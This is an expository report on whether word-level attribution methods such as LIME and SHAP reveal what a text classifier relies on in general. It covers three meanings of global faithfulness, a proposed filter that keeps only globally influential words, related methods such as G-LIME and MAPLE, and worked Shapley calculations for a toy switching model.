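# Do word-level explanations show what a text model relies on in general?

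## Word scores, global reliance and three meanings of faithfulness

Word attribution methods explain a text model's prediction by giving each word in the input a score for its contribution to that prediction. If a model labels a film review "positive", for example, each word in the review gets a score for its contribution to that label. Software usually displays the scores as coloured highlights. This is a local explanation, because it covers a single prediction, and a post-hoc one, because the analyst computes it for a trained model that nobody built to explain itself. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole set or distribution of inputs. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) analysed about 2,000 papers on interpreting language models and found that people who use such models without developing them favour two attribution methods, LIME and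 SHAP, probably because the software is easy to apply. They add that a physician will want a local explanation, for the patient at hand, while a scientist will usually want a global one.

*Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial in the SHAP software's documentation, shows the word scores a user sees. The texts are reviews from the film website IMDB, and the classifier is DistilBERT, a compact relative of the language model BERT, trained to label sentiment. One review opens with "Worth the entertainment value of a rental", and the model gives it a 98% probability of being positive. "Worth" scores +0.164, "interesting" +0.115 and "entertaining" +0.085, while "but" scores −0.114 and "nothing" −0.111.

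These highlights don't show that the model generally takes "but" as a sign of a bad review. The tutorial also scores a second text, a complaint about a science-fiction series with "cheap cardboard sets", and there "but" receives +0.055. The model wrongly gives this text a 92% probability of being positive. The highest score, +0.268, goes to "good" in a passage where the reviewer grants that other people think the series is good science fiction. Each set of scores may be a fair account of its own prediction, but neither is by itself evidence of how the model treats "but" or "good" in other reviews.

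### How the methods score words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single text. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and then fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, the explanation of a text $x$ is

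$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $z$ is a perturbed copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy retains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness. The term $\Omega$ limits the linear function $g$ to at most $K$ words. The coefficients of $g$ are the word scores.

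Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how the default version of LIME for text works. The program makes 5,000 copies of the text. For each copy, it draws at random how many distinct words to delete, picks that many, and removes every occurrence of each. It then weights each copy by how many words are missing and fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The bandwidth setting controls how quickly the weights fall off as more words are deleted, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the score for "came" is negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). Scores also vary somewhat because the deletions are random, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite documented instability across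 repeated runs.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Here the players are the $M$ words of the text, which form the set $N$, and the payoff is the model's output. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

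where $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the words in $S$ are known. The formula amounts to revealing the words one at a time, noting how much the output moves when word $i$ appears, and averaging over all possible orders. Suppose a model gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 with no words known, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.9 for "not bad". Then "not" moves the output by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.8 if it comes after "bad", for an average of 0.35. By the same arithmetic "bad" gets 0.05. The two scores add up to 0.4, which is the distance from 0.5 to 0.9.

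That last property is called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it along with two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The second, which they call consistency, is that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular weighting formula, but that with its usual weights LIME can violate local accuracy or consistency.

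For text, $v(S)$ is awkward to define because a classifier needs some input in place of the hidden words, and the choice matters a good deal. SHAP illustrates this with the sentence "I like this movie.", which the classifier scores at 5.16 on a log-odds scale. Replacing "like" and "this" with the model's own mask symbol lowers the score to 0.60, while replacing them with an ellipsis lowers it only to 4.22. The two words therefore contribute 4.56 or 0.94, depending on the replacement.

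Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, gives a rule in place of a list of weights. A set of words $A$ from the text is an anchor if the prediction nearly always survives changes to everything else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z\mid A)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\bigr]\ge\tau$$

Here $D(z\mid A)$ is a distribution of altered copies that keep the words in $A$, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.95. In "This movie is not bad", the pair "not" and "bad" is an anchor because the model still predicts "positive" at least 95% of the time when random words of the same part of speech replace other words in the sentence. Among rules that meet the threshold, the aim is to find the one that applies to the most altered copies. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) uses the same idea to score single words by the probability that the prediction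 holds when the word is kept. An anchor is also a local explanation, since the 95% refers to variations on one sentence.

Gradient methods look inside the model. A neural network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output changes as those numbers change. That gives a list per word, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) catalogues the usual ways: take the mean of the list, take its length (the $L_1$ or $L_2$ norm), or multiply it with the embedding itself, which is known as gradient times input:

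$$s(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

A norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word pushes towards "positive" or "negative". *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that gradient times input keeps this direction.

Plain gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that moved the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

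$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline.

Attribution methods can disagree even when their axioms are equally reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs have a baseline of 0 and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley approach splits it evenly, and they call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The scores depend on how a feature's absence is defined,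 the reference point, the path or perturbations used, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A word highlighted by one method may therefore not be highlighted by another, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from it.

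### What a word does in one text and in many

To compare a local score with the model's general behaviour, one needs a measure of that behaviour which does not depend on LIME or SHAP. The simplest starts from deletion. Let the effect of word $w$ in text $x$ be the model's output on the text minus its output with the word deleted:

$$\Delta_w(x)=f(x)-f(x_{-w})$$

If the word occurs several times, all its occurrences go, as in LIME's default version. In the "not bad" example the effect of "not" is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against a Shapley value of 0.35, because deletion looks only at the full text while the Shapley value averages over partial ones. (Tests that delete highly scored words to grade an explanation rest on the same operation and have difficulties of their own.)

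Now take a collection of $n$ texts, of which $n_w$ contain the word. There are two reasonable ways to define the word's global influence:

$$I_{\text{occ}}(w)=\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{x\ni w}\bigl|\Delta_w(x)\bigr|,\qquad I_{\text{prev}}(w)=\frac{n_w}{n}\,I_{\text{occ}}(w)$$

$I_{\text{occ}}$ is influence per occurrence, the average size of the effect over texts that contain the word. $I_{\text{prev}}$ weights that average by prevalence, the share of texts in which the word appears.

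Averaging a word's effect per occurrence can produce a different ranking from weighting it by prevalence. Imagine 10,000 reviews in which "masterpiece" occurs 50 times with a mean effect of 0.30, and "but" occurs in 6,000 reviews with a mean effect of 0.04. Per occurrence, "masterpiece" is more than seven times as influential as "but". Weighted by prevalence, "but" scores 0.024 and "masterpiece" 0.0015, which makes "but" sixteen times as influential. The per-occurrence figure shows how "masterpiece" affects the model's output when it appears, but explaining what drives most of the predictions requires taking prevalence into account.

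Existing work uses both averages and sums. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film-review sentences and averaged the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label over all test examples containing the word. For a bidirectional LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard at the time, "wonderful" scored 9.5, "worst" 7.7 and "love" only 1.7. SHAP's *text plot* tutorial sums absolute scores over ten reviews, so a word's prevalence also counts. The token "a" ranks near the top, partly because it is so common. Taking each token's maximum score instead gives a different summary. Mor and colleagues describe the same trade-off when the local scores are noisy, with sums favouring frequent words that the model ignores and averages favouring words that happened to occur once.

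The definitions use absolute values because a word like "but" can affect the model in opposite directions in different sentences. Li and colleagues kept the sign in their average, so a word whose deletion hurts the model in some sentences and helps it in others can score near zero. They report such reversals for ordinary sentiment words. For example, deleting "best" made the model more accurate on a sentence advising viewers that the best way to enjoy a film is to lower their expectations. Absolute values keep opposite effects from canceling out, but they lose the direction of each effect. A high global influence for "but" would show that the model reacts to the word across reviews, but not whether it treats the word as negative.

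### Three uses of "globally faithful"

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output. Researchers call faithfulness "global" in at least three senses, and results about one sense do not carry over to the others.

In the LIME paper, faithfulness is a property of the surrogate, the simple model $g$ that stands in for the classifier. A surrogate has global fidelity if it matches the classifier everywhere and local fidelity if it matches near the text $x$ being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues say that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which follows because the texts near $x$ are among all the texts. The match must hold at every input, since a surrogate that is right only on average could be badly wrong around one unusual review. Local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a linear surrogate that fits well around one review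 may fit nowhere else.

Words that matter globally may not matter in a particular prediction, and vice versa, as Ribeiro and colleagues note in the same passage. A toy model illustrates this. It labels every review containing "documentary" as positive, and labels any other review negative if it contains "slow" and positive if it does not. Across a typical collection, "slow" decides many predictions. But in a review of a slow documentary, deleting "slow" changes nothing, while deleting "documentary" flips the label. "Documentary" has no effect in reviews that lack "slow", so if slow documentaries are rare, its global influence is tiny on either definition. The toy rule is a perfect global surrogate for the model, so a locally decisive word can have little global influence even when the model is completely known.

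*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point with loan applications. Income alone may be enough to determine the decision for one applicant, meaning that other applicants with the same income would probably get the same decision. Income may still have low relevance over the whole population, because the model's decisions depend on combinations of features.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "globally faithful" in a different sense, to describe an explanation method whose explanations are faithful on every input. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method is globally faithful, and they observe that much of the literature consists of finding such counterexamples.

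In the remaining sense, which is the one that matters for the film reviews, an explanation is faithful if the words it highlights for one input are words the model relies on across inputs. This report calls that property global faithfulness of a local explanation. It belongs to a particular explanation, and one checks it by comparing the highlighted words with their global influence. A method could be faithful on every single input, as Jacovi and Goldberg's sense requires, and still lack it. For the slow documentary, such a method would correctly highlight "documentary", even though that word is not globally influential. Conversely, a crude program that highlighted "slow" wherever it appeared would always point to a globally influential word, but it would wrongly explain the prediction for the slow documentary.

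Anchors, published two years after LIME by Ribeiro and colleagues, who also wrote LIME, shows how this matters in practice. It gives LIME explanations for two sentences scored by an LSTM. In one of them "not" has a positive weight, and a reader who assumed the same for the other sentence would be mistaken. The paper calls this problem "unclear coverage", because a list of weights doesn't show how far from the original text the weights still apply. The Anchors method states its conditions explicitly, which is an improvement, but a reader who applies the "not bad" rule to an unrelated review also goes beyond the sentence on which the algorithm tested it.

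*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows earlier work in calling a plain gradient a "local" attribution and gradient times input a "global" one. Both explain a single prediction, so "global" here does not refer to the model's behaviour across texts.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and matters of degree

Plausibility is a separate quality and means how right an explanation looks to people. Highlights on "entertaining" and "interesting" look right for a positive review whether or not the model used those words. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. The judge would then act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe,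 Wang and colleagues (2025) find that the tension between plausibility and faithfulness is sharper in language models than in older systems because of language models' size and architecture.

Readers who grade explanations by how sensible they seem can also mark down an explanation that exposes a real defect in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so it is the kind of word a classifier would learn to use.

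For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. People who already understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Nor does better performance by users prove that explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

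Their other main argument is against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation is an approximation, smaller than the process it describes, so it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. Every method will therefore fail a strict standard, and each new counterexample adds little. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable in some regions of the input space but not others. In their view, a particular explanation could then be usable even if the method behind it fails elsewhere.

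This is persuasive, but Jacovi and Goldberg leave the measure to others, and without one "sufficiently faithful" is hard to dispute or confirm. They also point out that highlighting words assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They decline to endorse that assumption, and "not bad" clearly violates it. The global faithfulness of a local explanation is easier to grade. One can calculate the share of highlighted words whose global influence exceeds some threshold, or compare the order of the local scores with the order of the global ones. Either result will depend on the collection of texts, how deleted words are treated, and whether influence is measured per occurrence or weighted by how common the word is.

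## The case for showing only globally influential words

If readers want the highlighted words to be ones the model relies on across inputs, the most direct approach is to show them nothing else. A global filter does this by removing from a local explanation every word whose global influence is below a threshold. It works with LIME, SHAP or any other method that scores words, and takes four steps:

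1. Collect texts like those the model will handle, and estimate the global influence $I(w)$ of each word, either per occurrence or weighted by prevalence.
2. Choose a threshold $\theta$.
3. Explain one prediction as usual, so that each word $w$ in the text $x$ gets a local score $s_w(x)$.
4. Display only the words whose global influence reaches the threshold:

$$E_\theta(x)=\{(w,\,s_w(x)) : w\in x,\; I(w)\ge\theta\}$$

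The first two steps happen once per model, and after that filtering an explanation only requires looking up its words in a table. Filtering does not change the scores of the words that remain, so "but" can still have a negative score in one review and a positive one in another.

The measure of influence matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a model gives the probability that a review is positive, and an analyst measures three words in 1,000 reviews:

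| Word | Reviews containing it | Mean change per occurrence | Prevalence-weighted influence | Prevalence-weighted threshold of 0.01 | Per-occurrence threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 1.0 | 0.002 | dropped | kept |
| great | 150 | 0.4 | 0.06 | kept | kept |
| the | 950 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | dropped | dropped |

Deleting "refund" from the two reviews that contain it moves the probability from one end of the scale to the other, but the prevalence-weighted filter removes the word from both explanations. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to keep "refund" also keeps "the", whose weighted influence is nearly five times as high. A probability can't change by more than 1, so a word's prevalence-weighted influence can't exceed the share of texts that contain it. A threshold of 0.01 therefore removes every word found in fewer than 10 of the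 1,000 reviews, however much it changes the probability in those reviews.

The per-occurrence filter gets all three words right, but only because the example treats the measurements as exact. With real data, an average over two reviews is unreliable. When Mor and colleagues ranked words in product reviews, averaging ranked rare words such as "mouths", "files" and "wars" highly, while another formula did the same for "my", "it" and "the". A third formula, designed to balance the two, selected "wonderful", "happy", "broke" and "waste".

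### Why a filter might help

The argument for filtering starts from the noise in local scores. LIME's scores can change between runs on the same text, and retraining the model with a different random seed can change SHAP's. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that, across retrained models, scores for single inputs are at least as unstable on average as global scores, because a global score averages over many inputs. This reasoning is sound for the variance of the scores but less conclusive for rankings, because how often two words swap places also depends on the gap between their scores, which may be wide in a particular review.

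Noise matters more because readers seldom treat an explanation as a statement about one text alone. *ExSum* (2022) argues that people usually want to learn about the model's general behaviour, such as whether it relies on spurious correlations or discriminates against a protected group. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on explanations of two simple models. Feature-importance explanations were among the easiest to understand, but also among the most likely to lead participants to conclusions the explanations did not support. Participants who over-interpreted were more confident than those who recognised the limits. A warning label might help, but proponents of the filter can argue that it is safer to remove the words that would lead readers to a false generalisation.

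The remaining premise is that a word's influence elsewhere is independent evidence for highlighting it. For example, a review might have 100 distinct words, of which 10 affect the prediction. If a local method highlights 9 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, half of its highlights are wrong. If the filter then keeps 8 of the 9 correct words and only 2 of the 9 wrong ones, the reader sees 10 words, 8 of them correct. The filter removes one correct word and raises the share of correct highlights from 50% to 80%.

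These figures are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if words that matter in this review are more likely to pass the filter than words highlighted by mistake. This is plausible for a sentiment classifier, because "great" and "awful" each have much the same effect in most reviews. It is much less plausible for a model that depends on unusual combinations of words.

### Rare words and changing contexts

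Showing only globally influential words most obviously leaves out rare ones. *GLEAMS* (2024) fits a separate linear model to each region of the input space, takes local importance from the region's model, and aggregates across regions to get global importance. It deliberately discounts a feature that matters greatly in only one tiny region, so that the feature does not count as globally important. This discount is sensible for a summary of the model, but makes little sense for explaining a case inside that region, such as a customer review for which the model relied on "refund".

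Proponents can answer by measuring influence per occurrence and letting the filter remove a word only if it appears in a minimum number of texts. "Refund" would then stay, perhaps with a note that its global influence is unknown. This is a good answer, but it weakens the filter considerably. Most distinct words in a collection of texts are rare, so many of the noisy highlights the filter was meant to remove would also stay.

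Averaging across contexts can hide the influence of even a common word. Suppose a word occurs in 100 reviews, changing the output by 0.8 in five of them and not at all in the other 95. Its average influence per occurrence is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 removes it everywhere, including the five reviews where it matters. More data will not fix this, because the average is already accurate across all the reviews but far below the word's influence in those five.

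Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, found that globally influential features can hide locally important ones in LIME's explanations. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They then used LIME to approximate the border between the classes with a line near each of three points. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's border ran in a different direction near each point. When Laugel and colleagues instead sampled around the nearest stretch of border, the approximation's average local agreement with the classifier rose from 0.89 to 0.97. On a credit dataset, it rose from 0.67 to 0.85, while narrowing LIME's bandwidth achieved only 0.70.

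Those results concern numerical data, where LIME draws samples from the range of the whole dataset. For text, LIME deletes words from the review being explained, so there is less reason to expect the same distortion in word scores. The global filter would reintroduce that distortion by design, because the model's behaviour on other reviews would determine what the reader learns about this one.

One way to account for context is to calculate global influence over similar cases only. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) proposes one such method, R-LOCO. For each case in a dataset, it records how much worse the prediction becomes without each variable. It then groups cases with similar patterns of losses, assigns a new case to the nearest group, and reports that group's average as the explanation. A filter built on such groups could keep a word in the five reviews where it matters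 and drop it from the other 95.

Adapting R-LOCO to text would take some work, since it fits a new predictor without each variable in turn and a vocabulary has thousands of words. Grouping also has limits. Smaller groups account for context better but provide less evidence from other reviews. In a group of one, regional influence is just the word's effect in the review being explained, without independent support from other reviews.

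*VARSHAP* (2025) rejects global information in local explanations. It treats the dependence of SHAP scores on a global background distribution as a defect, and instead scores a feature by how much knowing its value reduces the variation in the model's output near the input. This principle is better for someone contesting a single decision. The case for the filter is stronger when the reader is auditing the model and looks at individual reviews only as samples of its behaviour.

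### Shared errors and missing reasons

If analysts build the global ranking from LIME or SHAP scores they already have for thousands of reviews, any mistake the method makes in every review will carry over into the ranking. Averaging the scores reduces random errors but not consistent ones, and adding up noisy scores causes problems of its own. In the invented review with 18 highlights, suppose the filter now passes 8 of the 9 false words as well as 8 of the 9 real ones. Half of the 16 words the reader sees are still wrong, even though they appear to have passed a second check.

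Global influence can be measured separately by deleting words and observing the output, but this measurement is only partly independent of the explanations. LIME and SHAP also work by removing words, so if a model produces odd outputs for sentences with gaps, the deletion measurements will share that error.

Some false highlights survive even a perfect global measurement. Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values can credit features that play no part in the prediction at hand, even with exact calculation and independent features. Their example is a function that uses one pair of variables when a switch is negative and another pair when it is positive:

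$$f(X)=(a_1X_1+a_2X_2)\,\mathbf{1}_{X_6<0}+(a_3X_3+a_4X_4)\,\mathbf{1}_{X_6>0}$$

When the switch $X_6$ is negative, $X_3$ and $X_4$ have no effect. They can still receive credit, because the Shapley calculation averages over cases where the switch is unknown. A text model might similarly rely on "funny" for comedies and "scary" for horror films. In a horror review, "funny" could then receive credit even though it has no effect on the prediction. The filter would keep it, because "funny" is influential across the collection.

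The most serious objection is that filtering can remove the true reason for a prediction. In the earlier toy model, "documentary" overrides "slow", so a slow documentary gets a positive prediction. If Shapley values are computed by deleting words, "documentary" scores +0.5 and "slow" scores −0.5. The filter removes "documentary" because its global influence is tiny, so the reader sees a positive prediction and one highlighted word, "slow", which counts against it. The filtered explanation is misleading, even though both original scores were reasonable.

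Displaying the total of the removed scores next to the remaining words would help. With Shapley values, the software could add a line reading "other words: +0.5". The reader would then know that something important was missing, but not what it was. Showing "documentary" in grey, with a note that it rarely matters in other reviews, would also tell the reader which word it was. This seems to me the best form of the proposal, although it no longer filters anything.

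### Methods that tie local explanations to global information

The underlying goal is to find globally faithful explanations of complex models that people can interpret, which Ribeiro and colleagues called a challenge in their 2016 paper on LIME. Researchers have since connected local and global explanations in several ways, most of which set different requirements for a feature than the filter does.

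Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require that an explanation hold for every past case it covers. They give the example of an applicant whom a model refuses credit and who receives the explanation "credit history not greater than 10 years". If the model approved someone else with an equally short history, the explanation is not globally consistent. For a case $x_e$ that the model $f$ labels $y_e$, a rule $h$ must satisfy

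$$h(x_e)=y_e,\qquad h(x_i)=y_e\;\Rightarrow\; f(x_i)=y_e\quad\text{for every case } x_i \text{ in the dataset}$$

and it must be simple enough to understand. Among such rules they prefer short ones with large support, meaning that many past cases satisfy them. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives a real example: for all 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73, the model predicts a high risk of default. Finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but Rudin and Shaposhnik reported in the 2023 version that their algorithms take seconds on credit data.

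A globally consistent rule must match the model's output on every review it covers, whereas the filter tests a word's influence. If the model labels both "refund" reviews negative, then "reviews containing 'refund' are negative" is a consistent rule with a support of two, even though the prevalence-weighted filter would drop the word. "Reviews containing 'great' are positive" is not consistent if the model labels even one of those 150 reviews negative. Rudin and Shaposhnik also stress that a rule can be true whether or not the model uses the feature in it, which is why they call their rules "summary-explanations". For example, "refund" might appear only in reviews that the model labels negative because of other words.

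The guarantee covers only past data. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) found that rules from Rudin and Shaposhnik's set-cover algorithm and from Anchors are often not globally consistent. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) notes that fully consistent rules can be hard to find and relaxes the requirement. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) takes a related approach, making all local explanations agree with a single decision tree that approximates the whole model.

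SelfExplain, from Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, is designed for text and builds the explanation into the classifier. It adds two layers to a pretrained language model (XLNet or RoBERTa, both from 2019). The local layer divides the input into phrases and estimates what the label probabilities would be without each one. A phrase's relevance is the resulting drop in the score of the predicted label. The global layer searches a store of phrases from the training data for those whose internal representations $q$ are most similar to that of the whole input, $u_x$:

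$$p(q\mid x)=\frac{\exp d(u_x,q)}{\sum_{q'}\exp d(u_x,q')}$$

where $d$ is cosine similarity. Training rewards both layers for predicting the correct label. For a sentence about a film lacking "a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the local layer picked out "the lack of", and the global layer retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed".

Fourteen graduate students in computer science compared SelfExplain with two older methods on 50 film-review sentences. Rajagopal and colleagues report a 32% gain in how adequately the explanations seemed to justify the prediction, and a 29% gain in understandability over the best alternative. Both ratings measure plausibility. In a test closer to measuring faithfulness, three judges tried to predict the model's output for 16 examples, and the explanations improved their performance by an average of 22%. This result is encouraging, but the sample is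 very small.

Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the explanations alone. It reached 93% accuracy with the globally retrieved phrases, compared with 90% for the full text. The researchers suggest that the phrases help to clarify the input. But SelfExplain's global layer learns to retrieve phrases that predict the label, so the phrases could reveal the label even if they had little influence on the decision. The layer also adds similar phrases from other texts, rather than checking, as the filter does, whether the highlighted words in this text have influence elsewhere.

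Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022) built GLANCE to explain image classifiers and tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. It trains a second network to imitate what the classifier has learned and to generate images from a set of underlying features. It then changes one feature at a time and measures how the others respond, to build a graph of how the features affect each other. This graph is the global explanation, and the importance scores for a single image come from the same features. GLANCE therefore derives local explanations from a global description, while the filter starts with a local explanation and removes parts of it. Both of GLANCE's explanations are less reliable if the second network imitates the classifier poorly.

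### Close relatives of the filter and how far anyone has tested it

G-LIME comes closer to showing only globally influential words. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first compute a global explanation from a whole dataset, then fit each local explanation with a penalty for differing from the global one. The penalty acts as a soft filter, under which a word with little global influence can keep a high score if the local evidence is strong enough. They report more stable, consistent and accurate explanations than LIME's. Pulling every explanation towards a fixed target should increase stability even if the target is wrong, so the gain in accuracy is more informative.

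The earliest implemented method similar to the filter appears to be MAPLE, from *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018). MAPLE trains a random forest and ranks features by how much they improve the trees' first splits. To explain a case, it fits a linear model to similar training cases using only the top $d$ features in the global ranking, with $d$ chosen for accuracy on held-out data. Like the filter, MAPLE excludes globally weak features from every local explanation. But it excludes them before fitting, so the coefficients of the remaining features can adjust, whereas the filter leaves the remaining scores unchanged.

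Plumb and colleagues used MAPLE and LIME to explain another model's predictions on eight numerical datasets. MAPLE's explanations predicted the model's response to small changes more accurately than LIME's on seven of them, and the difference on the eighth was not statistically significant. With larger changes, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features, which is discouraging for text, which has thousands of features. MAPLE also chooses its neighbouring cases differently from LIME, so neither result isolates the effect of the global selection.

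Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of the global selection, but only on prediction accuracy. Adding the selection to an otherwise identical local method reduced the error from 0.531 to 0.331 on crime data with 103 features, and from 0.881 to 0.764 on music data with 70. On housing data with 12 features, the error rose from 0.409 to 0.419. Discarding globally weak features can evidently help a local model when there are many of them, but better predictions do not prove that the explanations are more faithful.

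No published study appears to have tested whether applying the global filter to word scores makes explanations more faithful. The closest experiment, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), compares local and global scores for a model's internal features rather than for words. A direct test would need to compare each filtered explanation with one that shows the same number of words, chosen by highest local score. Otherwise, any improvement might come from showing fewer words.

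## What can be proved about local and global importance

We can settle part of the argument over the global filter with mathematics alone. The earlier example of a model that relies on "scary" for horror films and "funny" for comedies needs only three inputs, so we can calculate every score exactly.

### A model with a switch

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ record whether a review contains "horror", "scary" and "funny", with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The model is

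$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\begin{cases}x_2 & \text{if } x_1=1\\ x_3 & \text{if } x_1=0\end{cases}$$

If a review contains "horror", the model outputs 1 when "scary" also appears and 0 when it doesn't. If the review doesn't contain "horror", the output depends on "funny" in the same way. Suppose each word appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. For a review that contains all three words, the output is 1. Deleting "funny" doesn't change the output, because "horror" is present and the output depends only on "scary". Deleting "horror" doesn't change it either, because the output then depends on "funny", which is present. Deleting "scary" changes the output to 0.

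Shapley values need the expected output for every set of known words:

| Known to be present | Expected output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 |
| horror | 1/2 |
| scary | 3/4 |
| funny | 3/4 |
| horror, scary | 1 |
| horror, funny | 1/2 |
| scary, funny | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

The three words can appear in six orders. In the three orders where "funny" comes after "horror", it adds nothing. In the other three it adds 1/4, because it is not yet settled which word the model will check for. The average is 1/8. "Scary" adds 1/2 when it comes after "horror" and 1/4 when it comes before, which averages to 3/8. "Horror" adds 1/4 in one order, subtracts 1/4 in another and does nothing in the remaining four, so it gets 0. The scores 0, 3/8 and 1/8 add up to 1/2, the difference between the average output and the actual one.

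Deleting "funny" changes the output for half of the reviews that contain it, those without "horror". Deleting "scary" also changes the output for half of the reviews that contain it, and the same is true of "horror". The filter therefore keeps all three words or drops all three, whatever its threshold.

Software for text often replaces hidden words with a blank instead of averaging over their presence and absence, which makes the problem worse. If a hidden word counts as absent, the Shapley values become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so "funny" gets as much credit as "scary". LIME's regression gives the same three numbers if all eight possible copies of the review have equal weight. Giving more weight to copies close to the original helps. If the regression uses only the original and the three copies with one word deleted, the scores are 0, 1 and 0.

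Whether 1/8 is a mistake depends on the question. "Scary" and "funny" together guarantee an output of 1 with or without "horror", so "funny" is informative to someone who doesn't know whether "horror" is present. But 1/8 is misleading to someone who asks what the output depends on in this review.

The theorem behind the switching example from Amoukou and Brunel covers any model that applies different linear rules in different box-shaped regions of the input space, provided the features are independent. The credit for an inactive feature grows with the probability of being in a region where the feature is active. Here it works out as

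$$\phi_3=\tfrac12\,P(x_1=0)\,\bigl(x_3-\mathbb{E}[x_3]\bigr)$$

If only 10% of reviews mention horror, the score of "funny" in this review rises from 0.125 to 0.225, and that of "scary" falls from 0.375 to 0.275. The scores change because the other reviews are different, even though this review and the model are the same.

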